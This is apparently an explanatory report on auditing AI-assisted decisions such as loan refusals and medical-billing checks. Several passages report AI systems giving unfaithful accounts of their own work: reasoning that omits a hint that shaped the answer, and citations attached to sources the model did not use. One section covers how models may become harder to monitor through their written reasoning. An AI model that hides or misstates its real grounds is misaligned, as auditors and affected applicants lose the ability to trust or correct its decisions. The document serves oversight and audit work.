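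These percentages depend on how cases are classified. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The percentages also come from exam questions, and faithfulness varies by task. Lanham and colleagues, whose work Young reviews, shortened chains of thought or inserted mistakes into them, and found that the effect on the answer differed substantially between tasks. A lender therefore cannot assume that a published rate applies to its own loan files.

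A lender that stores only the model's final answer, without its reasoning, may be discarding the more informative part. In Young's study, a keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers, a gap that *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines further. A keyword does not prove that the model relied on the hint.

An auditor should weigh what the reasoning mentions differently from what it leaves out. If the reasoning mentions the senior officer's note, the auditor can test whether the note affected the decision, but the note may have decided the case even if the reasoning leaves it out.

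Written reasoning may become less useful for monitoring models as they improve. Jeffrey Wang and colleagues studied this indirectly in OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), measuring how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning and how far it can control what its reasoning contains. Models that predicted text better after initial training were better at solving problems without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards, and training on model-written text could each increase a model's control over its reasoning. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute also reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that leading models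 increasingly solve hard problems without written reasoning.

A system can be designed so that its answer depends on its reasoning. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a model translates a question into a program, which ordinary software then runs. Like an explicit rule, the program itself produces the answer. The model can still mistranslate the question, and the method does not work for open-ended questions that nobody can reduce to a program.

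### Citations to documents the model did not use

Many systems retrieve documents before they answer and then cite them, a design called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation faithful if the system retrieved the document, the document supports the claim, and the document had a causal effect on the claim. A citation can meet the first two conditions but fail the third if the model answers from its training and then attaches a document that agrees, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation.

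To look for it, they gave one model, Command R+, real users' questions and five retrieved passages each. They then copied a short cited phrase from the model's answer into a different passage and ran the question again. Among the reruns in which the phrase reappeared, the model cited the altered passage 12 per cent of the time when that passage had been chosen at random, 55 per cent when the first answer had cited it for something else, and 57 per cent when it was relevant but uncited.

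Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control with no planted phrase. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. When the researchers added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead, although the Ledger article was still available. The citation switched like this for 9.1 to 14.8 per cent of claims on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and for 2.9 per cent on a set drawn from the web. Three versions of the model trained further with rewards for correct answers did no better overall.

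The control casts some doubt on the 55 per cent figure. If a test counts a citation anywhere in the new answer, a passage that the model had already cited for another claim will score 100 per cent even without a planted phrase. The 57 per cent figure does not have this problem, because the model had not cited those passages before. Even a citation that moves does not quite prove that the original one was unfaithful. The planted words are in the new passage, so the test mainly shows how easily matching words attract a citation.

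*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested the causal link more directly by replacing a value, such as a date, with a false one throughout the retrieved passages and asking the question again. A model that reports the false date has used the passages, and one that repeats the original date has answered from memory. Across six models, between 1.2 and 15.7 per cent of the claims that could be classified came from memory. Within one family of models, the rate was 1.2 per cent for the smallest and 13.3 per cent for the largest. For that largest model, the rate was 8.5 per cent when the date was shifted by two to five years and 17.6 per cent when it was shifted by more than a century.

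Readers could not tell from the citations which claims came from a model's memory. In the four larger models, between 89 and 100 per cent of the claims from memory carried a citation, about the same as for claims from the passages. Software that checks whether a passage supports a claim was no better than chance at identifying the claims from memory. In about a quarter of the records from the largest model in the family, however, the output included the planted value, the value from memory and a warning that the source seemed wrong.

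All these experiments used questions about public facts, which a model could have memorised. The model is unlikely to have memorised Alex's salary, but it may have seen many other lenders' credit policies in training. It could therefore take a debt limit from memory and cite this lender's policy for it. If the two limits happened to match, nobody would notice until the lender changed its policy.

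### Reports of which factors mattered

A lender could ask the model to score how much each item in Alex's file influenced the refusal. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) does something similar with models that judge whether two records describe the same thing. Its prompts ask for a score for each feature, and for changed records that would reverse the judgement, but they don't specify how the model should work these out, and no explicit procedure calculates the scores. If the model reported that debt had an influence of 0.8, it would have generated that number in the same way as the rest of its text, even though the number would look like a measurement.

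The wording of the request can at least make a model's report testable. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) studies models that take both images and text. Its prompts distinguish describing an input from using it, and instruct the model to credit an input only if its answer would have been different without it.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit an input so that their own decision would change. Larger models succeeded more often. Prompts that guided the models with rationales made the edits smaller and closer to the evidence people would choose, but those edits changed the decision less often. The explanations had become more convincing but less faithful, which is a problem for any organisation that judges explanations by asking staff whether they make sense.

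Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, judge an explanation by whether it helps predict what a model will do when the input changes. In one example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in 1 of 30, which is good evidence that the names had misled it. The researchers then trained models to predict whether such edits would change their own behaviour, and the models improved even on kinds of input they had not trained on. Training them to write open-ended explanations gave mixed results.

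### Judging the reasons on their merits

The best defence of generated reasons is that people do not demand faithfulness from one another. A judge may form a view early in a hearing and find the supporting law afterwards. An appeal court reads the written reasons and checks whether the evidence supports the facts, whether the judge has the law right and whether the conclusion follows, without trying to reconstruct the judge's thinking. People are also unreliable at reporting their own thinking. Wenshuo Wang cites research in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly switched.

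This defence succeeds when the stated reasons settle the case and someone can check all of them. If the policy requires the lender to refuse everyone with a ratio of 35 per cent or more, and payroll records confirm that Alex's is 40 per cent, the refusal is correct under the policy even if an employment gap prompted the model to refuse. The lender could build this check into its software, so that the model only proposes refusals and none goes out until a rule has confirmed the stated ground.

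The defence is much weaker when the lender has discretion. Suppose the policy allows the lender to refuse applicants whose ratio is above 35 per cent but does not require it. The model refuses Alex and approves Dana, who has the same ratio. Alex's refusal cites a true fact and a real policy, and each file looks proper on its own. If the model treated them differently because of their addresses or ethnic backgrounds, an auditor could find this only by comparing cases or altering the inputs.

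A judge's reasons offer some protection against this, because lawyers can cite them in later cases and appeal if a court departs from them without good cause. A model's reasons for refusing Alex do not limit how it treats Dana unless the lender records and enforces them.

Good reasons are also insufficient where the law requires an account of how a decision was actually made, as the GDPR and Regulation B do. A sound reason that played no part in the decision could cost Alex money. Alex might pay off the debts, apply again and be refused again because of the employment gap.

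### What a rule trace leaves out

Rule traces have the opposite weakness, because they give the cause of a conclusion without its justification. William Clancey, a member of the MYCIN project, analysed this problem in 1983 in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*. One of his examples was a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. A trace could show that the rule had fired because the patient was seven, but the rule did not contain the reason for the age limit, which is that the drug builds up in growing bones and teeth and can permanently discolour the teeth. A doctor needs to know this reason to judge when a dangerous infection might justify an exception.

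Clancey also found knowledge hidden in the order of a rule's conditions. One rule tested whether a patient was over 17 before it tested whether the patient was an alcoholic. The age condition kept the program from asking whether young children were alcoholics, but in a trace it looked like one more piece of medical evidence.

The limit of 0.35 in Alex's trace raises the same problem. The lender may have derived it from its own records of unpaid loans, copied it from a competitor, or kept it from a time when interest rates were lower. The trace would be identical in all three cases. Rudin similarly distinguishes explaining how a model works from explaining how the world works, and a rule trace does only the first.

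A language model could easily write a persuasive rationale for the 0.35 limit, but the auditor would have the same doubts about that rationale as about any other generated explanation. A dated record of who set the limit, and on what evidence, would be far more useful.

### Explanations from inside the model

A third option is to examine the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes an input. Interpretability researchers can alter an internal component and see whether the output changes, so in principle they can produce causal explanations without relying on the model's own account. Van Dort and Heuss (2026) used this approach in *How Do LLMs Cite?* to identify the components of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that determine whether it attaches a citation. They found that these decisions depend heavily on shallow cues, such as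 whether two passages refer to the same person or thing. This fits the example of the cartoon cited for Heath Ledger.

An auditor may not be able to use interpretability methods. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that most of these methods require direct access to a model's weights and activations, while the most powerful models are often proprietary. The results can also be hard to apply. For example, knowing that two layers of a network interact would not help a loan officer decide whether to overrule a refusal.

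Tools that only read activations also don't necessarily help people predict what a model will do. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI agent three such tools and asked it whether particular edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. The agent did no better with any of the tools than it did by reading the transcript alone. The tools' outputs usually described both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never linked them. For one tool, the output included an explicit statement that the feature caused the behaviour for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that did change behaviour. Similar tools had helped in earlier tests where researchers had trained a hidden behaviour into a model, so success in those tests may not carry over to ordinary behaviour.

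Two competent auditors might also get different explanations from the same model. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured this for circuits, which are parts of a network that supposedly account for a particular behaviour. The study tested GPT-2 small, an old language model, on completing a sentence with the right person's name. Mahale varied seven analytic choices, such as how to measure a circuit's performance, and took every option from published work. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement of the kind a provider might file under Annex IV of the EU AI Act.

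Mahale ran 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a statement. Among these, 73.2 per cent of pairs gave different statements. The most common statement (41.1 per cent) placed the behaviour in the model's early layers, and the next most common (28.5 per cent) placed it in the late layers.

Agreeing on a method in advance would still leave much disagreement. When Mahale standardised the most influential choice, the performance measure, 59.4 per cent of pairs still disagreed. Much of this came from differences in circuit size, but among circuits of the same size, with size left out of the statement, 27 per cent of pairs disagreed about which layers were responsible. The circuits did carry some information, since at a fixed size they were more consistent than random ones. The study covers one small model and one task, so the rate for the models that lenders use could be higher or lower.

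Mahale proposes that anyone who files an explanation of this kind should declare the range of defensible methods and report what share of them lead to the same statement. An auditor could already ask a provider for that figure. In Mahale's study, no version of the statement reached 80 per cent agreement, the loosest threshold set in advance. The simplest statement for an affected person came closest, at 73 per cent.

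## Mapping which steps a rule decides and which a model decides

A lender may call its software rule-based because a rule issues every refusal, even if a language model supplied the income figure the rule tested. The rule trace then shows how that figure led to the refusal, but not how the model produced it. Before testing anything, an auditor needs a map of the decision path that shows which values come from records, which from a model and which from people.

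### Four entries for each condition

The auditor starts from the recommendation and works backwards, listing every condition that can change it. The list should include conditions that developers tend to regard as mere plumbing, such as which version of the credit policy applies on a given date. For each condition, the auditor records who or what sets its value, from which source, who can change it, and what happens when it is missing. For Alex's application under the document-reading design, the map might look like this:

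| Value | Who or what sets it | Source | Who can change it | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly debt, $2,000 | A database query | Credit bureau record | The bureau, and staff with write access | The software stops and alerts an officer |
| Credit score, 680 | The bureau's scoring model | Bureau report | The bureau | The software stops and alerts an officer |
| Monthly income, $5,000 | A language model | Employer's letter | Whoever edits the model's instructions or replaces the model | The field stays blank and the debt rule does not fire |
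| Debt limit, 0.35 | The credit committee | Credit policy | Anyone who can edit the rule file | The software does not start |
| Final decision | A loan officer | The recommendation and the file | A senior officer | The application waits |

Alex's credit score and debt are both stored in database fields, but another company's statistical model calculated the score, so where the software stores a value doesn't reliably show where the value came from.

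The fourth column should name everyone who can change a value in practice, which may include people the policy doesn't authorise, or the company that hosts the model. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, tested models that choose a software agent's next action from a list. When they repeated one hosted model's decisions five days later, 3.7 per cent of 2,783 (about 100) had changed. A lender's income readings could shift in the same way without anyone at the lender editing anything. Sarker (2026), in *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI*, proposes storing each decision with its sources, the versions of the model, prompt, policy and workflow, the responsible reviewer and the reason for any override. Nobody has tried Sarker's framework in the field, but an auditor with such records could see which version of each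 component produced Alex's refusal.

Documentation and interviews are enough for a first draft of the map, but the auditor should check it against the code and some trial cases. In *Hybrid AI Patterns*, a survey of thirteen ways to combine language models with rules, Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026) describe two faults that an auditor relying on documentation could easily miss. In a "Silent Rule Override", code outside the rules alters a model's reply before the rules receive it. They found this in a hackathon system that recorded "yes" whenever it could not reach the model. In a "Decorative Check", the software runs a check and stores the result, but no later step uses it. To find an override, the auditor can compare the model's raw reply with the value that the rule received. To find a decorative check, the auditor can make the check fail in a trial case and see whether the outcome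 changes.

### Why a rule-based system may depend on a model's reading

Rules need definite values, such as a number or a yes or no, but much of the evidence in a case file is free text. When a model extracts a value from that text, the rules treat it exactly like a figure from a payroll database.

Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026), in *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, show how one misread fact can make a result wrong. In their design, a model translates a written policy into a logic program once. For each new case, a model fills in a list of facts without seeing the policy, and a solver (ordinary software that applies logical rules) works out the result. In a tax case, a small model read gross receipts of $29,314 as $29,114. The solver calculated correctly from the wrong figure, and the result was off by $1,956. In an airline case, the same model classed a flight from Wuhan to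 Portland as a United States route, so the solver applied domestic baggage fees. In both cases, the only mistake in a rule trace would have been the value it started from.

Some conditions leave the whole judgement to the model. Nair and colleagues tested a workplace policy with simple rules, such as a ban on working under the influence of drugs. The small model reacted to the keywords in a reminder that vaping before meetings was against the rules, and the solver classed the reminder as unsafe. On this policy, the combined design was right in 93 to 97 per cent of cases, and models given the policy as a prompt were right in 95 or 96 per cent. The rules added nothing because the model had already decided the difficult part. On airline fees, where the facts are mostly objective, the combined design was right in 94 to 100 per cent of cases with the three larger models, while direct prompting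 never exceeded 38 per cent.

A lender could create the same problem by adding a rule that refuses applicants whose employment is "unstable". If a model judges stability from the employer's letter, the model effectively decides those cases, even though a rule issues the refusal. An auditor would not discover this by counting the rules in the file. For each fact that a model reads, the auditor should ask whether a different reading would have reversed the outcome.

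Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning*, measured what a rule adds once a model has read the conditions. They tested eleven models on three tasks, comparing results when a rule combined the model's readings and when the model combined them itself. The average F1 score, which falls with both false positives and missed cases, was 79.8 per cent with the rule and 70.1 per cent without it. The rule added about 20 points for statements about who could join a clinical trial. It added less than one point for deciding whether evidence was hearsay, because the hard part was interpreting the evidence.

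A model may also write the rules. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a system in which a language model drafts rules from legislation, each linked to the clause that authorises it, and a solver applies them. Nair and colleagues also had a model write their logic programs. The map should therefore record who or what wrote each rule and who approved it, because the auditor will need this information when checking whether the rule is right.

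### How reading errors add up

Suppose a lender approves an application only if three conditions hold, and a model reads each one correctly 95 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three readings are correct is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86 per cent, so about one application in seven contains at least one misreading. With ten conditions, the chance that every reading is correct drops to about 60 per cent. To get all three readings right 95 per cent of the time, the model would need to read each condition correctly about 98.3 per cent of the time.

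Errors may not be independent, since a badly scanned letter could spoil several readings at once. If the errors always occurred together, all three readings would be correct in 95 per cent of applications. In the worst case, where errors never occurred together, the figure would be 85 per cent, which is close to the figure for independent errors.

Under a rule that requires all three conditions, an applicant who meets them all is wrongly refused whenever the model misreads any of them, which happens about 14 per cent of the time. An applicant who fails exactly one condition is wrongly approved only if the model misreads that condition and reads the other two correctly, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 4.5 per cent. A policy that approved anyone who met at least one condition would have the opposite tendency. To know which kind of mistake to expect, an auditor therefore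 needs to know how the rules combine the model's readings, as well as that the model is "95 per cent accurate".

If a model does every step, a single accuracy figure would not show how often it gets the facts right but still chooses the wrong action. Li and colleagues asked models factual questions about a situation and, separately, which action to take. For the six most accurate systems they tested, between 73 and 85 per cent of wrong actions occurred in situations where the model had answered every factual question correctly. In situations constructed so that the facts fully determined the right action, ordinary code that combined the models' own factual answers chose correctly 96 to 100 per cent of the time. Rules can thus remove many of the errors that models make in combining facts, but they cannot correct a misread fact.

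### A medical-billing check, step by step

Hölter, Geis and colleagues (2026), in *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification*, describe a system that divides this work explicitly. It checks whether a doctor's clinical notes and a fee catalogue support the services on a bill. The catalogue is synthetic, with 14 billing codes modelled on the German fee schedule for doctors. The system works in six steps:

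1. **Choose the rules by date.** The catalogue has one release for 2024 and another from 1 January 2025. The software selects the release that was valid on the treatment date. If it does not find exactly one, it stops without calling the model.
2. **Check quantities.** The software adds up the units claimed under each code and compares the total with the maximum. Three blood samples break the 2024 limit of two but are within the 2025 limit of three. Splitting a claim across several lines does not avoid the limit. A code that is not in the catalogue produces a finding that no rule applies.
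3. **Check exclusions.** Some services cannot appear on the same bill, such as a brief consultation in person and a detailed one.
4. **Ask the model about each item.** The model receives the clinical notes, the code, the quantity, and the catalogue's description and documentation requirements. It returns one of three verdicts: the notes support the item, contradict it, or lack required information.
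5. **Check for a quotation.** A verdict of support or contradiction must come with a passage that appears word for word in the notes. If no such passage is present, the software replaces the verdict with "decision basis incomplete", but keeps the original verdict on record.
6. **Derive the outcome.** The software looks through all the findings in a fixed order of precedence: "not supported", "not evaluable", "insufficient documentation", "supported". The first of these that any finding calls for becomes the outcome.

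The order in the last step means that one contradiction or broken limit makes the whole bill "not supported", even if information is missing elsewhere. A bill is "supported" only if it passes every rule check and every item has a supporting verdict with a quotation.

The model works in only one of the six steps, but the correct outcome depends on its verdicts in 28 of the 36 test cases that Hölter and colleagues wrote. In six other cases, the rules settle the outcome whatever the model returns. The remaining two contain an unknown code, and the model could change their outcome only by wrongly reporting a contradiction. The researchers chose the cases to exercise different parts of the system, so the proportions for real bills could be quite different.

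Case b02 shows the benefit of deriving the outcome from the findings. The bill lists the treatment of a small wound and a code "I1", which does not exist. The notes mention a blood sample, whose code is I01. The researchers also gave each model the whole task in a single prompt, with the complete catalogue and the same order of precedence. Given this prompt, qwen3:14b correctly marked I1 as having no applicable rule but still declared the whole bill "supported". Under the six-step system, the same model found support for the wound treatment, and the software returned the correct outcome, "not evaluable", because of the unknown code.

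Case c01 shows a drawback of the quotation check. The bill includes an examination, but the notes state that no such examination took place. The model gemma4:31b correctly reported a contradiction but supplied no quotation, so the software blocked its verdict and returned "not evaluable" instead of "not supported". Neither outcome approves the bill, but a reviewer who saw only the outcome would not know that the notes contradicted the bill. An auditor could find both the correct verdict and the reason the software blocked it in the stored record.

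### What the billing test found

Hölter and colleagues ran four models under three conditions: the single prompt, the full system, and the system without the catalogue's documentation requirements. The table gives the number of correct outcomes out of 36, with false acceptances in brackets. A false acceptance is a bill judged "supported" that should have received a different outcome.

| Model | Single prompt | Full system | System without documentation requirements |
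|---|---|---|---|
| gemma4:31b | 35 (0) | 28 (0) | 31 (2) |
| medgemma:27b | 19 (14) | 22 (5) | 20 (10) |
| qwen3:14b | 32 (2) | 33 (0) | 31 (3) |
| qwen3:4b | 32 (0) | 28 (1) | 32 (1) |

Compared with the single prompt, the full system agreed with the reference answers more often for two models and less often for the other two. Across all four models, correct outcomes fell from 118 to 111 out of 144, while false acceptances fell from 16 to 6. Most of the drop in false acceptances came from medgemma:27b, which wrongly accepted 14 bills with the single prompt and 5 with the full system. An insurer that worries mainly about paying unsupported bills might accept this tradeoff, particularly with a weak model. With gemma4:31b, the full system had little to improve because the single prompt had produced no false acceptances and only one wrong outcome.

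The quotation check explains part of the lost agreement. It blocked 21 verdicts across the two conditions that used it, and 19 of those had been right. It also gives weak protection against bad evidence, because a quotation can pass with a single letter or digit that appears in the notes. It takes a separate check to tell whether a longer quotation supports the verdict. Handschuh and colleagues had a similar problem with a small model of 8 billion parameters. Their strict quotation rule rejected correct values, and the model extracted 45 per cent correctly with the rule and 60 per cent alone. An auditor should ask how many correct readings such a check rejects, because it partly measures how well a model copies text.

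The documentation requirements were more clearly useful. Of the 14 test items that lacked required information, gemma4:31b identified 13 with the written requirements and 7 without them, while medgemma:27b identified 5 with them and none without. The other two models also did worse without them, though by smaller margins. An explicit evidence rule can therefore improve a model's reading as well as control what follows from it. Some requirements were ambiguous, however. One listed "small, superficial, uncomplicated" for a wound without making clear whether the notes had to mention all three.

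These results come from one run per model on short cases that Claude Fable 5 drafted and two of the researchers edited. The four models are small enough to run on a clinic's own computers, which helps protect patient records, but stronger models might do better in any of the three conditions. The system keeps a record that human reviewers could inspect, but the researchers did not test any reviewers, so the study provides no evidence that they would find more errors with it.

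### When the software should not answer

Abstention is useful to an auditor only if the record includes the reason. A clinic can resolve "insufficient documentation" by completing its notes, whereas "not evaluable" may require someone to correct a code, add a rule or rerun the model. Handschuh and colleagues recommend keeping a failed call to the model, a reply in the wrong format, an unclear judgement and an unknown fact as separate results. If a lender stores all four as "no income found", an auditor cannot tell whether the applicants sent poor evidence or the model was offline.

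Hölter and colleagues call their design "fail-closed", meaning that a missing rule, failed assessment or missing quotation prevents approval. Many systems do not work this way. In the lender's map, a blank income field stops the debt rule from firing. If the software treats applicants as eligible unless a rule refuses them, Alex could pass the debt test by sending a letter that does not mention income.

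Sadowski and Chudziak explain the choice between two ways software can treat a fact missing from the record: as false, under a "closed-world" assumption, or as unknown, under an "open-world" assumption. The choice makes no difference to a rule that approves applicants only when several positive facts are present, because a missing fact stops the rule either way. It matters when a rule depends on a fact being absent, such as one that approves anyone with no recorded defaults. Under the closed-world assumption, that rule would approve both an applicant with a spotless history and an applicant with no credit file.

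Nair and colleagues allow defaults so that their solver can give the most likely outcome when a question leaves out facts. This is reasonable for an airline passenger who wants an estimate of a baggage fee, but risky for a loan or a medical bill. They also suggest asking the user for the missing information. The map should list each default separately, with the name of the person who approved it.

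Sarker argues that even when software has a value, it should abstain or refer the case to a person if its sources conflict or lack the necessary authority, no matter how confident the model is. An unsigned letter, for example, might lack that authority.

The auditor can test the last column of the map by submitting a complete trial application, removing one piece of evidence at a time, and then disconnecting the model. The result of each run should match the one listed in the map. The auditor should also ask how often the software abstains in normal use, because software that always abstained would be useless even though it would never make a false acceptance.

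### Other ways to divide the work

The billing system mostly follows the design that Handschuh and colleagues call "Model as Sensor", in which a model proposes facts and rules decide whether to accept them. Their survey includes several other designs in which an auditor would find the steps divided differently between rules and models.

In "Division by Competence", the rules decide every case they cover. The model assesses only the remaining cases, and its assessment goes to a person as a note. The auditor should check that the rules leave those cases open and that the person decides them instead of treating the note as the decision. No measurement yet isolates the effect of this design.

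A "Fail-Safe Union" lets rules and a model each make the outcome stricter, but neither can make it more lenient. If the model fails to reply, the software holds the case. Handschuh and colleagues report results from a hackathon project that used this approach to process 500 synthetic invoices, 300 of which it should have rejected or held. The model alone paid 178 of the 300, the code checks alone paid 89, and the combination paid none. The combination also held 7 of the 200 legitimate invoices, compared with 2 for the model alone. In an earlier blind test, before the developers had added some of the checks, the combination paid 29 of 600 bad invoices. Handschuh and colleagues took these figures from the project's files and did not rerun the tests. The design suits payments because a delay usually costs much less than a fraud. It would suit emergency care badly because withholding treatment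 can itself cause harm.

"Model Selects, Rules Write" limits the model to choosing numbered passages and writing the text around values it never sees. The software inserts the exact passages and figures. A lender could use this for Alex's refusal letter, with the debt ratio taken directly from the rule. The model could still choose an irrelevant passage, but it could not misquote the policy or change the ratio.

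Rules can also control the order of the work. In "Rules Steer the Model", rules choose each question in an interview, and a model phrases the question and judges the answer. In tests with synthetic intake interviews of 4 to 96 questions, this design reached the right decision in all 770 runs. A model that applied the same rules by itself was right in 39 of 60 interviews with 64 questions and 31 of 60 with 96, and 45 of its 50 errors were unsafe. In interviews of up to 48 questions, the two designs showed no measurable difference in accuracy. The tests used the researchers' own rule engine and mostly one family of models, so the length at which a model starts to fail will probably differ in other systems.

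For short and easy tasks, a model alone may be the better choice. In a review of five clean documents, it was right in all 12 runs and cost 0.28 cents per case, compared with 0.72 cents for the combined design. A lender with a short credit policy might reasonably choose the model alone. The auditor's map would then have a single entry for everything between Alex's file and the recommendation. The auditor would have no intermediate values to compare with the employer's letter or the credit policy, and would have to learn how the model decides by changing the file and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

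## Checking the rules and the results they give

The lender's software can apply its debt limit correctly to every applicant and still treat them wrongly. The credit committee may never have approved the limit, may have changed it last month, or may have set it so low that it turns away people who would have repaid. An auditor who has mapped the decision path therefore has seven things to check about the rules: their authority, version, coverage, conflicts and exceptions, thresholds, inputs and accuracy. The auditor can settle most of the first four with the rule file, the written policy and some trial cases. Checking thresholds and inputs takes both reading and data, and measuring accuracy requires knowing the right answers for a sample of cases. It makes sense to check authority first, because measuring a rule's accuracy is wasted effort if the lender had no right to apply it.

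### What the auditor can learn by reading

For each rule, the auditor asks for the clause of a law, policy or professional guideline that permits it. An explicit rule may have no such clause, as with Australia's Robodebt scheme, which unlawfully claimed debts from welfare recipients. More often, the clause exists but differs from the rule. If the credit policy requires officers only to "consider" refusing applicants above 35 per cent, a rule that refuses all of them removes the officers' discretion.

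The auditor next checks whether the software used the correct version of the rules. Suppose the lender raised its limit from 0.35 to 0.43 on 1 March. Alex applied on 26 February with a ratio of 0.40, and the software decided on 3 March. Alex fails under the old limit and passes under the new one, so the policy has to specify whether the application date or the decision date determines which limit applies. The auditor can then pull every decision from the weeks around the change and compare the version recorded in each trace with the version that should have applied.

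To check coverage, the auditor looks for cases that no rule handles. Each condition can be true, false or missing, so two conditions give nine combinations and ten give 59,049, which software can list in moments. An applicant with no income is a good test case because calculating the ratio of debt to income would require dividing by zero, and the program might crash, skip the rule or approve the loan. The list shows where the gaps are, and the lender's case records show how many people they affect. Neither reveals circumstances that nobody thought to include, such as debts in a spouse's name. The auditor is more likely to find those in complaints and in officers' reasons for overriding the software.

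The same list also shows where rules conflict. Suppose another rule approves people who have been customers for at least ten years and have ratios up to 0.45. If Alex has banked there for twelve years, one rule refuses the loan and the other approves it. The result depends on which rule has priority or, in careless software, on which comes first in the file. Missing exceptions are harder to find because they aren't in the rule file. The auditor has to check each clause of the policy against the file, as well as trace each rule back to the policy.

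A reviewer can read a threshold rule to confirm that its number matches the policy and that it handles the boundary correctly. The rule that refused Alex uses "above 0.349999" to mean 0.35 or more. Someone who earns $50,000 a month and owes $17,499.98 has a ratio of 0.3499996, which is below 0.35, but the rule still refuses them. This will affect hardly anyone. Testing cases just below, at and just above each limit will find such flaws quickly.

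Whether 0.35 is a sensible limit depends on repayment, but the lender's records show only whether approved borrowers repaid, not whether Alex would have. If many borrowers just under the limit default, the limit is probably too loose. To find out whether it is too strict, the lender needs repayment records for people above it. It could use loans from a period when the limit was higher, or approve a small random share of applicants just over the limit and accept some losses.

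### Forbidden inputs and proxies

A rule file lists every input, so the auditor can compare the list with the characteristics that the law or the lender's policy forbids. The list may also include proxies, which are inputs that stand in for forbidden ones, as a postcode can for ethnicity. An auditor may suspect a proxy from reading the file, but needs data on both the input and the forbidden characteristic to confirm it.

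In *Governance by Evidence*, Veskoukis and Kalles (2025) checked on a large scale whether laws cover the inputs used in published decision trees. A decision tree reaches an answer through a series of simple tests, so each path through it is a readable rule. Their search of two scholarly databases returned 19,405 records across 12 sectors. Automated screening cut these to 4,686 papers on decision trees in the expected sector, and 596 of those named at least one clear input in the abstract. A language model extracted the inputs, sorted them into categories such as health or financial data, and judged from quoted paragraphs whether each of 13 European and American legal frameworks covered them. This gave 2,329 input-law pairs in which the model judged with high confidence that the law regulates the input.

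A human reviewer then checked a sample of 1,000 records without seeing the model's labels. At each of the five stages, the reviewer confirmed between 76 and 94 per cent of the model's positive results. Multiplying the five shares gives about 0.415, so Veskoukis and Kalles reduced their total from 2,329 to about 967. More than half of the regulated inputs came from healthcare. The researchers applied the same correction to every sector, so the sector shares could be off if the model made more mistakes in some sectors than in others.

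"Regulated" here means that a law attaches duties to the data, and a hospital model can have good reasons to use a diagnosis. The study also relied on abstracts and did not test fairness. An auditor can still use its method of citing the exact legal paragraph for each input and having a person check a blind sample of the labels.

To check for proxies, the auditor can test how well the rule's inputs predict the forbidden characteristic. If postcode alone predicts ethnicity much better than chance, a rule that uses postcode could treat ethnic groups differently without naming them. That is a reason to compare the groups' results, but it does not prove discrimination, since an input such as debt ratio may also differ between groups and there may be a sound business reason to use it.

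### Forty-two rules, one of them fit to answer

Experts can write rules that sound right and predict badly. Al Ameen (2026), in *Reading Is Not Leaking*, describes software that reads a company's public record, such as job adverts and interviews, and infers private facts about it, so that companies can see what outsiders could work out. The software includes 42 hand-written business rules. One infers a hiring freeze when job adverts stop after a period of hiring. Al Ameen measured each rule's precision, the share of its firings that are right, on computer-generated companies kept apart for the purpose, and gave each rule one of four statuses:

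- An "earned" rule may answer a question. The lower end of the confidence interval for its precision must beat a guess of the most common answer, on the companies where the rule fires. One rule passed, with a precision of 0.74.
- An "informative" rule beats the overall frequency of its answer but not that guess. The software shows it as a weak guess along with its measured precision. Three rules fell here.
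- A "hypothesis" has no measured advantage, so the software displays its conditions only as context.
- An "uncalibrated" rule has conditions that never occurred in the generated companies, so the test gave no information about it.

The other 38 rules were hypotheses or uncalibrated. All 42 could have produced tidy traces.

A rule's precision means little without a comparison. One informative rule infers steady hiring from adverts that continue at a low, even rate. It was right 73 per cent of the time on fresh test companies, almost the same as the earned rule, while 47 per cent of all companies had steady hiring. It still could not answer by itself, because it had not beaten the common guess. A lender's rule that predicts repayment with 90 per cent precision would likewise add little if 89 per cent of all applicants repay.

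The figure of 0.74 partly reflects how the generating program makes companies behave, and results from its companies did not always hold for companies from other sources. Al Ameen used generated companies to choose the best method for each question. These choices gained 1.3 correct answers per company on 300 other companies from the same program, but did no better than guessing the most common answer on 16 synthetic companies written separately.

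A rule can also pass a replay test and be wrong. The software certifies its best-supported answers, and a replay test reruns the recorded rule on the recorded evidence to check that it gives the same answer. For one company, the software read that salary letters were going to around 400 of the team and certified a headcount of 400, but the true figure was 450. The replay still gave 400, because the software had read the sentence correctly and the error was in its formula, which treated the number of people getting letters as the total headcount. Elsewhere the same formula treated "a 14-person team" as a whole company. Because the formula was explicit, Al Ameen could restrict it to company-wide totals, which removed these team-size errors without losing any correct certified answer.

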